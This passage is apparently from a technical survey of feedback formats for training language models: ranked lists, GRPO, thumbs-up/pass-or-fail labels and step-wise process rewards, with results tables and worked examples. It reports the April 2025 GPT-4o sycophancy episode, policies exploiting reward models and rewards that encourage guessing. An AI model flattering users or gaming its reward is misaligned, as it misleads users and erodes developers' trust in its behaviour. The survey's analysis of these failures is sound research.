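Liu and colleagues at Google tested this on Reddit summaries and on conversations with an assistant. A 770-million-parameter model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and a larger reward model compared them in pairs to produce the labels. All the methods in the table used the same lists. The win rates show how often another language model judged a method's response better than a reference response. Human raters also picked the best of the three methods' responses or declared a tie.

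| Loss | Summaries, win rate | Conversations, win rate | Summaries, people's choice | Conversations, people's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs, equal weights | 67.1% | 44.8% | 19% | 20% |
| Plackett-Luce | 67.1% | 43.3% | 16% | 20% |
| LiPO | 68.3% | 47.9% | 40% | 27% |

The win rates have margins of error of about one point, so the evidence for LiPO is stronger for conversations than for summaries. People preferred LiPO in both. With a policy of 11 billion parameters, its lead in win rate was only 1.0 to 1.4 points. Liu and colleagues also trained on human rankings of three responses. LiPO then scored 27.1% and DPO 25.5%, but with only 155 test prompts this difference could easily be due to chance.

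The Plackett-Luce loss did no better than equally weighted pairs, despite its theoretical advantage. That advantage depends on people's rankings following the Plackett-Luce model, but these lists came from a reward model's comparisons. The loss also uses only the order of the labels. As Liu and colleagues point out, it treats labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 the same as 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, even though the second set is almost a three-way tie.

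### Choosing the best one or two

An annotator can rank only part of a list. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) presents Ranked Choice Preference Optimization, a method based on existing mathematical models of how people choose from a set of options. It can train on a choice of the single best response, or on a ranking of the best $k$ with the rest left unordered. In the Plackett-Luce model, the probability of a single best choice is the first factor of the product, and the probability of a top-$k$ ranking is the product of the first $k$ factors. For the pen question, the probability of picking A as the best of the three answers is 0.665, and the order of B and C doesn't affect the loss. *STAIF* (2026) uses the same formula to train on one good response against several bad ones.

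Tang and Feng also used a Mallows model, in which the probability of choosing a response depends on its position in an underlying ranking, not on the size of the gaps between scores. If the probability halves with each place down the ranking, an annotator picks the best of three responses with probability 4/7, the next with 2/7 and the worst with 1/7. They suggest that ignoring the gaps makes the method less sensitive to noisy feedback.

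They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on lists ordered by a reward model. The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, another benchmark on which a model judges answers. AlpacaEval 2 also has a win rate corrected for answer length.

| Model of choice | Feedback | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry (DPO) | Pair | 32.6% | 40.2% | 41.2% |
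| Plackett-Luce | Best of the set | 35.6% | 48.1% | 41.3% |
| Plackett-Luce | Top two | 35.8% | 47.7% | 40.1% |
| Mallows | Pair | 36.5% | 48.7% | 39.3% |
| Mallows | Best of the set | 36.3% | 51.2% | 39.2% |
| Mallows | Top two | 37.2% | 53.0% | 42.0% |

Tang and Feng conclude that richer feedback improves alignment. The uncorrected win rates support this conclusion, but most of the gain on AlpacaEval 2 disappears after correcting for length, so much of it probably came from longer answers. The Mallows model also did well with ordinary pairs, which suggests that the choice of preference model mattered at least as much as the use of lists.

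How a developer uses a list also affects the results. When Tang and Feng split the top-two rankings into pairs and trained on all of them with DPO, the model scored 29.6% on Arena-Hard, 3 points below ordinary DPO. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that DPO did better with all the pairs from a list than with one pair per prompt.

### GRPO scores a group without ranking it

GRPO also works with several responses to one prompt, but its feedback is point-wise, because a reward model or a program scores each response separately and the training code then compares the scores. Song nevertheless puts GRPO's group-wise training data in the same category as lists.

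*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a cheaper alternative to PPO. PPO's critic is usually about as large as the policy, and it must predict the reward from every token although the reward model typically scores only the finished response. GRPO removes the critic and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

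$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Every token of the response gets this advantage, and the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big)\right]$$

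$T_i$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the current policy divided by its probability when the response was sampled. A positive advantage makes the response's tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, which removes the incentive to push a token's probability much further in one round. The last term estimates the KL penalty at that token.

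Suppose A, C and B again have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2/3} \approx 0.82$. If A's reward rises to 5, the order stays the same but the advantages change.

| | Reward | Advantage | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.22 | 5 | 1.39 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.46 |
| B | 0 | −1.22 | 0 | −0.93 |

C goes from average to below average, although its reward and rank are unchanged. If GRPO used only the ranking, both sets of rewards would give the same advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. Rewards of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 give the same advantages as 2, 1 and 0, even if differences as small as 0.01 are within the reward model's margin of error.

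If all three rewards are 1, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0, so the formula becomes 0/0. Implementations avoid this by adding a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) describes, which makes every advantage 0. The group then contributes only the KL penalty, whether the responses are all excellent or all terrible. This happens often with pass-or-fail rewards.

*DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses to each of about 144,000 mathematics questions. No person could rank that many responses to every question, so the paper used a reward model, which can easily score them one at a time. GRPO raised the accuracy of the paper's 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

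### Tired annotators and noisy ranks

Zhu and colleagues cite research on human memory and attention, including a recommendation that people compare no more than seven options. InstructGPT's longest lists exceed that limit. The best and worst responses are often easy to identify, but several mediocre ones in the middle may have no clear order. If annotators can mark ties, they don't have to guess.

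Experiments have given mixed results on whether longer rankings help. With five responses, Tang and Feng's Mallows method won 51.2% of the time on AlpacaEval 2 when it used only the best response, 53.0% with the top two, 52.6% with the top three and 51.1% with the top four. They suggest that the lower ranks are harder to judge and add noise. However, these differences are small compared with the standard error of about 1.7 points. A reward model also did the ranking, so we can infer little about human fatigue from these results.

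Liu and colleagues found that LiPO kept improving as the lists grew, while the other losses improved less reliably. LiPO gives little weight to pairs with similar labels, so mistakes in the middle of the list should do less damage. Its labels also average many comparisons, which reduces noise. But the number of pairs to compare grows quickly with the length of the list.

Some recent methods allow for uncertainty about the order. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) trains the policy to be robust to rankings that may be ambiguous. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) uses partial orders, which don't have to rank every pair. In the bicarbonate example, Response D shows its calculation and Response E recommends the right dose, so neither is better on every criterion and a Pareto ranking would leave them unordered.

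### When a ranking is worth asking for

Rankings make the most sense when the prompt takes a long time to read and there are already several responses to it. They can also reveal groups of annotators with different tastes, which pairs alone can't. If a developer has a fixed budget and needs to cover many subjects, pairs on many different prompts may be better than the 36 overlapping pairs from ranking nine responses to one prompt.

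For human annotators, a short list or a choice of the best one or two responses seems a sensible compromise. Tang and Feng's results improved somewhat even when the set grew only from two responses to three. When a reward model does the ranking, longer lists are practical, and the developer has the model's scores as well as the order. LiPO's results suggest keeping those scores, since they show which differences in rank are large enough to matter.

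## Binary feedback: thumbs up or down, and pass or fail

Pair-wise and list-wise feedback require at least two responses to the same prompt, but a chatbot's user usually sees only one. The user can press thumbs up or thumbs down, which gives the developer a yes or a no for that response. A program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem also gives binary feedback, as a pass or a fail. The two signals have different weaknesses because the thumb records whether the user liked the response and the program records whether the answer was right.

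### KTO: one response, one label

DPO can't learn from a thumbs up unless the dataset also contains a worse response to the same prompt. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) removed this requirement. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people value uncertain gains and losses.

According to prospect theory, people judge an outcome $z$ by how far it lies above or below a reference point $z_0$. Each extra dollar gained matters less than the one before, and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman fitted a formula to people's choices between gambles:

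$$v(z) = \begin{cases} (z - z_0)^{0.88} & \text{if } z \ge z_0 \\ -2.25\,(z_0 - z)^{0.88} & \text{if } z < z_0 \end{cases}$$

With these median values, a gain of $100 is worth about 58 and a loss of $100 about −129, so a typical person would refuse to bet $100 on a coin toss.

KTO applies the same idea to responses. The outcome is the log-ratio $r = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, which is DPO's implicit reward without the factor $\beta$. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the powers of 0.88, which made training numerically unstable, with the S-shaped logistic function $\sigma$. The loss is

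$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is labelled good} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is labelled bad} \end{cases}$$

- $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the average of $r$ over the policy's own responses.
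- $\beta$ sets how quickly the curve flattens out.
- $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are the weights for good (desirable) and bad (undesirable) responses. $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two applies, and it only keeps the loss from going below zero.

If the policy raises $r$ for good responses by drifting away from the reference model in general, the reference point $z_0$ rises too and the loss doesn't improve. Sampling new responses to calculate $z_0$ would be slow, so the training code pairs each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt and averages $r$ over these mismatched pairs. If the average is negative, the code uses zero instead.

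In the pen question, suppose one user gives A (the right answer with working) a thumbs up and another gives B (the wrong answer) a thumbs down. The table uses the two policies from the DPO example and the exact value of $z_0$, with $\beta$ and both weights set to 1.

| | $z_0$ | $r$ for A | Loss on A | $r$ for B | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
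| First policy (A 0.48, B 0.08) | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.49 | −1.83 | 0.09 |
| Second policy (A 0.06, B 0.01) | 1.29 | −1.61 | 0.95 | −3.91 | 0.01 |

The DPO loss is the same for both policies. KTO compares each response with the reference point instead of with the other response, so its loss on A nearly doubles under the second policy.

But the update that would repair the second policy is weak, because KTO multiplies each update by the slope of the S-curve, which is 0.25 at the reference point and only 0.05 for A under the second policy. The model therefore learns little from any response whose reward is far from the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as useful when labels are noisy, since a response labelled good but given a very low reward may be mislabelled. They also warn that KTO may ignore examples that are correct but hard to learn.

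### KTO and DPO on the same data

In the main experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues split each preference pair into one good and one bad example, then used GPT-4 to judge the trained models. KTO did about as well as DPO in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters when both followed supervised fine-tuning. Without that stage, KTO did better on the Llama models, partly because the DPO versions gave rambling answers. On GSM8K, the set of school word problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 40.0% after DPO and 53.5% after KTO.

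These examples still came from pairs, so the researchers also tried unpaired data. When they kept only one response to each prompt, which halved the data, KTO still scored 50.0% on GSM8K. In another test, they discarded up to 90% of the good examples, leaving one good response for every ten bad ones, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO still did better than one trained with DPO on the full data.

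The weights made this possible. If $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of good and bad examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights so that $\lambda_D n_D$ is between 1 and 1.5 times $\lambda_U n_U$. With one good example for every ten bad ones, setting $\lambda_U$ to 1 puts $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15. This gives gains slightly more total weight than losses, whereas in prospect theory people weigh losses more heavily. For tasks such as preventing toxic answers, they suggest giving the bad examples more weight.

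Prospect theory is therefore better seen as the inspiration for KTO than as the reason it works. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that people almost certainly don't value text the way they value gambles. Removing the reference point lowered the GSM8K score from 53.5% to 49.5%, while instead replacing the S-curve with $\log \sigma$, the curve in the DPO loss, lowered it to 42.5%. Most of the advantage over DPO on this test seems to have come from the S-curve, which flattens for badly misjudged examples.

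Other teams have had less success with KTO. The *Motif 2.6B Technical Report* (2025), on a small language model, states that DPO consistently performed better than KTO on a mixture of preference datasets. Ethayarajh and colleagues expected DPO to do better when preferences contain little noise and few contradictions, so both results may be correct for the data used.

### Binary Classifier Optimization

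Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, explain why separate labels can teach a policy to put good responses above bad ones. Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) treats the implicit reward $\hat r = \beta r$ as the output of a classifier that predicts thumbs up or thumbs down. If the good response has implicit reward $a$ and the bad one $b$, the two losses are

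$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \log\big(1 + e^{b-a}\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{classifier}} = \log\big(1 + e^{b-a} + e^{-a} + e^{b}\big)$$

The classifier's loss contains two extra positive terms, so it is always larger than the DPO loss. If training makes the classifier's loss small, the DPO loss must be even smaller, so the good response must have a higher reward than the bad one, even though nobody compared them.

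For the first policy in the table, the DPO loss is 0.10 and the classifier's is 0.63. BCO narrows the gap by subtracting a constant $\delta$ from both rewards. The best $\delta$ for a single pair is the midpoint of its two rewards, here −0.68, which lowers the classifier's loss to 0.55. Real binary data has no pairs, so BCO uses the midpoint between the average rewards of the good and bad responses.

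The argument also assumes that the good and bad responses answer the same kinds of prompt. If a chatbot writes well but codes badly, most of its thumbs up will be on writing and most of its thumbs down on code. A classifier could then do well by learning that code is bad. BCO corrects for this by weighting the bad examples:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\big[\log \sigma(\hat r - \delta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\left[\frac{p(\text{good} \mid x)}{p(\text{bad} \mid x)} \log \sigma(\delta - \hat r)\right]$$

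A small separate model estimates $p(\text{good} \mid x)$, the probability that prompt $x$ came from the thumbs-up data. If this probability is 0.2 for a coding prompt, a thumbs down on it has a weight of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If it is 0.8 for a writing prompt, a thumbs down has a weight of 4, so the rare complaints about writing count for more.

Jung and colleagues simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback by counting a helpfulness rating of 5 as a thumbs up and anything lower as a thumbs down. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with the plain classifier loss beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers 12.2% of the time. Adding the shift raised this to 13.8%, adding the weighting raised it to 14.8%, and adding both raised it to 16.2%. KTO did not improve the same model on two of the three datasets.

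BCO uses the $\log \sigma$ curve, although that curve did badly in Ethayarajh and colleagues' experiment. The curve stays steep when a response labelled good has a very low reward. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes this as an advantage because such examples continue to affect training. But if the label is wrong, BCO makes a large update in the wrong direction, whereas KTO would barely change the model.

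### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

KTO and BCO can compensate for scarce or uneven labels, but the labels don't show why somebody pressed a button. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

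OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes in the update, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI said that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses and had "likely" amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

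OpenAI did not blame the thumbs signal alone. It said the signal is often useful, since a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong, and that users' stored memories can sometimes make sycophancy worse too. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account reports an experiment that removed the thumbs signal and kept the other changes, so how much the signal contributed is unknown.

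The tests before launch had a related weakness. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and measured their thumbs up and thumbs down, among other things. A model that has learned to please users who rate responses should do well on that measure. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and has since said it would add one.

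### Pass or fail in DeepSeek-R1

Flattery doesn't affect the result when a program checks the answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used such programs to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, so that a program could compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, a compiler ran the model's code on prepared test cases. The model was also rewarded for putting its reasoning between the required markers, but no person or reward model judged the reasoning itself.

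DeepSeek used GRPO to train a pretrained model that had not had any supervised fine-tuning. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The model learned to write much longer reasoning, check its work and try other approaches, although the reward measured none of these directly.

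A single bit was enough partly because GRPO compares responses in a group. DeepSeek sampled 16 responses to each question. If a fraction $p$ of them are right, GRPO's advantage formula reduces to $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for a right answer and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for a wrong one.

| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
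| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |

A right answer to a hard question is therefore reinforced much more strongly than a right answer to an easy one. The program scores each answer only one or zero, but the group's scores together show how hard the question is for the current policy.

The large number of responses also helped. Training ran for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step, and used about 5.3 million responses in total. Automatic checks make it practical to grade that many, and with so many graded responses, training can better distinguish good habits that lead to right answers from luck.

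The third reason is that the pass-or-fail bit measures what the developer wants. The answer to a competition problem is either right or wrong, whereas a thumbs up reduces a mixed opinion to one bit. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for these tasks because it had seen policies exploit them during large-scale training.

Checks can still make mistakes. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *RLBFF* that a checker may reject "180 minutes" because the reference answer is "3 hours". Checks also ignore everything they don't measure. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning, for example, was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language when it trained the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, even though this slightly lowered performance. It also used binary feedback for safety, training a reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe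 or unsafe.

### Why one bit rewards guessing

A pass-or-fail reward gives no partial credit. If code must pass every test, a program that fails one of 20 tests gets the same 0 as a program that doesn't run. This kind of reward also encourages guessing. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both get 0, while a guess with a 30% chance of being right gets 0.3 on average. The policy therefore maximizes its reward by always guessing, and it gets no extra reward for indicating that an answer is a guess.

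Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence $q$, from 0 to 1, after each answer. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward works out as

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

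This is highest when $q = p$, so the model does best by stating its confidence honestly. Its average reward is then $p^2$, so it should also choose the answer most likely to be right. For a guess with a 30% chance of being right, the average reward is −0.40 if the model states 100% confidence, 0.09 if it states 30%, and 0 if it states 0%.

Forecasters also use a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes without limit. If it replaced the Brier score, the honest 30% guess would earn −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0, so the model would do better by being wrong on purpose. This can't happen with the Brier score because it is bounded.

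Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The third row adds a second model trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

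| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Pass or fail | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Pass or fail, with a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Pass or fail, with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and removed nearly all of the calibration error. On the other tests, ordinary pass-or-fail training worsened calibration, while the new reward roughly halved the error. When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, adding the term barely changed accuracy (72.7% with it, 72.9% without) and reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10.

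Telling the pass-or-fail model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. An average error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. The model also still guesses, because even a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns a small reward, but users can see that it is a guess.

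### RLBFF: one question for each principle

A thumbs down may mean that an answer is wrong, rude or too long. Reinforcement Learning with Binary Flexible Feedback (RLBFF), from Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA, ties each label to one principle, such as "clarity" or "accuracy of information". The judge sees the prompt, the response and the principle, and says whether the response satisfies that principle. RLBFF uses these verdicts one at a time instead of adding up many of them, as rubric scoring does.

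Wang and colleagues prefer yes or no to a five-point scale because they expect people to differ even more in how they use the scale when they rate a single principle. People can more easily agree on whether an answer is concise than on whether it is concise or very concise.

They took their labels from existing written comments on about 40,800 pairs of responses. One person commented that a response with corrected code followed the user's requirements but could use more inline comments. A language model extracted two labels from this, a yes for following requirements and a no for inline comments, and quoted the words that supported each. The researchers dropped the 13.8% of verdicts that were "partially". They kept a principle, such as following requirements, only if all three people who commented on the response had mentioned something similar. This cut 1.2 million principles to about 100,000,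 or 33,000 after merging duplicates. In a small check, volunteers agreed with 88.9% of the extracted labels.

The reward model learns to answer "Yes" or "No", and its score is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two words:

$$r = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No})$$

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.9 and "No" 0.1, the score is 2.20. At 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.41. A model trained on yes-or-no labels can therefore give graded scores, but they measure the model's confidence rather than the quality of the response.

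The table compares this model with others trained on the same prompts and responses. RM-Bench and JudgeBench test whether a reward model picks the better response.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, trained on preferences | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Yes or no, always asked about helpfulness | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Yes or no, many principles, always tested on accuracy | 81.9 | 70.9 |
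| Yes or no, many principles, tested on the most relevant one | 83.6 | 76.3 |

Switching from preferences to yes-or-no labels accounts for only a small part of the gain. Much of the rest comes from giving the model the principle that matters for each kind of question, information that the Bradley-Terry model doesn't receive. That is a fair advantage if a developer knows what to ask for, but it isn't evidence that binary labels are better in themselves.

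Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO, using a version of the reward model that reasons before it answers. The policy's score on Arena-Hard-V2 rose from 44.0% to 55.6%, compared with 47.5% when using the Bradley-Terry model. This comparison gives RLBFF an advantage, because the Bradley-Terry model scores without written reasoning.

### When developers choose binary labels

Binary labels are the natural choice when responses arrive one at a time, as they do from chatbot users. They also let a developer use responses that can't be paired. In *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026), KTO could use all 951 good and 920 bad responses, but DPO needs a good and a bad response to the same prompt. Only 614 prompts had both, which gave 742 pairs. Proximalized Preference Optimization, the repaired version of DPO, also works with binary labels. If a developer already has clean comparisons,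 splitting them into good and bad loses information, and DPO is usually the better first choice.

Developers who train on users' thumbs up or down need another signal to balance them, such as a reward for accuracy, and a test for flattery that doesn't depend on users' approval. Pass-or-fail checks are the best option when a program can verify the answer and the policy succeeds at least occasionally. If the policy never succeeds, every response earns zero, so the developer needs easier questions or feedback on the intermediate steps.

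## Step-wise feedback: PRM800K's labels on lines of mathematics

In step-wise feedback, the judge marks each line of the working and so can give partial credit, which pass-or-fail checks don't allow. OpenAI released the best-known collection of such marks, PRM800K, in 2023. It has 800,000 labels on the steps of solutions to competition mathematics problems.

### What the annotators marked

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-4 to write solutions with each step on its own line. Annotators labelled steps in these solutions to problems from MATH. A positive step was correct and reasonable, and a negative one was incorrect or unreasonable. A neutral step was ambiguous, such as a poor suggestion that was technically valid. In the pen question, "12/3 = 4" would be positive and "4 × 2 = 6" negative. "12 + 2 = 14" might be neutral, because it is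 true but doesn't help.

The neutral label let the researchers decide later whether to count these steps as positive or negative. Other projects define their labels differently. *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers many subjects, labels a correct step "OK" even if it adds little, and labels a step "BAD" if it takes extensive effort to verify, even if it might be right.

The training set covers 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Lightman and colleagues preferred solutions that had a wrong final answer but that their current reward model rated highly, because each of these had to contain a mistake the model had failed to detect. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

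Annotators stopped marking at the first incorrect step, partly to keep the comparison with outcome labels simple. Both kinds of label give the same information about a correct solution, but step labels also show where the first mistake is in an incorrect one. Labels on later steps would have given step-wise feedback a further advantage. Stopping early also kept the labelling work similar for both kinds, because without an answer key an annotator has to look for the first mistake anyway to decide whether a solution is correct.

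### From step labels to one score

A process reward model (PRM) learns to predict these labels. It reads a solution and, at the end of each step, gives a probability that the step is correct. With only two labels, the loss for a solution of $S$ steps is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PRM}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{S}\Big[\,y_j \log p_j + (1-y_j)\log(1-p_j)\Big]$$

where $y_j$ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, and $p_j$ is the model's probability.

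To choose among whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues scored each one by multiplying its step probabilities, which gives the probability that every step is correct. Response A, with step probabilities of 0.98 and 0.96, would score 0.94, while Response B, with 0.98 and 0.05, would score 0.05.

Multiplying the step scores penalises longer solutions. Twenty steps scored 0.98 each have a product of 0.67, while five steps scored 0.95 each have a product of 0.77. Some later projects use the lowest step score instead, which would favour the longer solution here.

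### Choosing among 1,860 solutions

Lightman and colleagues had the fine-tuned GPT-4 write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. A reward model picked one solution per problem, and a program checked that solution's final answer.

| How the solution was chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Process reward model | 78.2% |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4% |
| Most common final answer | 69.6% |

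The process reward model's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. It also did best on recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, where it scored 72.9% and the outcome reward model scored 63.8%.

The two reward models had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues ran a second comparison with smaller models. They used the large process reward model in place of annotators and gave the same solutions either step labels or a single label each. Step labels produced better reward models at every dataset size. Single labels from the large model worked better than those based only on the final answer, which mark a solution correct even when faulty reasoning led to the right answer.

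These experiments tested only reward models. Lightman and colleagues used the step scores to choose among solutions, and never used them to train the policy, the model that wrote the solutions. *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of the work, lists as one benefit that step rewards directly train a model to reason in ways people endorse, but the experiments did not test this.

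### Right answers with wrong working

An earlier DeepMind study, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), had found little difference in final answers between the two kinds of feedback. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. One version learned from its own solutions that had reached the right answer, and another imitated worked solutions written by people. The table shows how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step.

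| Training | How the answer was chosen | Wrong final answer | Wrong step despite right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

One problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model trained on its own solutions wrote that "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day" before correctly answering 12, so a check of the final answer can't catch the mistake.

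The first two rows are the famous comparison, but they compare human examples with answer checking, so they provide little evidence about marks on steps. The last two rows test step marks, and there the difference is small. The figures for wrong steps are also uncertain. The 11.4% would be 4.8% if an error counted only when both annotators saw it, and 18.0% if one annotator was enough.

Uesato and colleagues offer an explanation for the small difference. Their outcome reward model had learned only from labels on final answers, yet its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels only 77%. Spotting a bad step is probably easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where bad steps more often lead to results that look good.

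Lightman and colleagues say that a more capable base model, harder problems and much more feedback could explain their larger gap. Uesato and colleagues had only 9,856 step labels.

### Labels from sampled continuations

Human step labels are expensive, especially for difficult mathematics. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with sampling. They define a good step as one that has the potential to lead to the right answer. To label a step, a language model continues the solution from that point $N$ times, and a program compares the final answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ with the known answer $a^*$. The soft label is the share that match:

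$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{\text{number of } a_j \text{ equal to } a^*}{N}$$

The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer and 0 if none does. Suppose the model writes eight continuations from each of three steps in the pen question.

| Step | Continuations that reach 8 euros | Soft label | Hard label | A person's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "12/3 = 4" | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 | Right |
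| "4 × 2 = 6" | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 | Wrong |
| "12/3 = 4, so each pen costs 4 euros" | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 | Wrong |

One continuation after "4 × 2 = 6" corrects the mistake, which is enough for a hard label of 1. The third step makes a false claim about the price of a pen, but most continuations still multiply 4 by 2 and get the right answer, so even its soft label is high. Conversely, a correct step on a hard problem scores zero if the model can't finish the solution.

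More continuations make the soft label more precise but can make the hard label less accurate. If a model recovers from a certain mistake 10% of the time, the chance of at least one recovery is 34% with four continuations and 57% with eight. When Wang, Li and colleagues checked 160 steps by hand, hard labels from four continuations were 86% accurate, and accuracy fell with more continuations. They still trained on hard labels from eight continuations, because hard labels were convenient and the reward model worked about as well with either kind of label.

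They also trained policies on the step scores. PPO with a reward at the end of every step raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. PPO with an outcome reward model reached 81.8% on GSM8K and 31.3% on MATH.

On MATH, a reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels even outperformed one trained on PRM800K's. But the comparison favoured Math-Shepherd, because its dataset was four times larger and its training solutions came from open models similar to those that wrote the solutions being judged. PRM800K's training solutions came from GPT-4.

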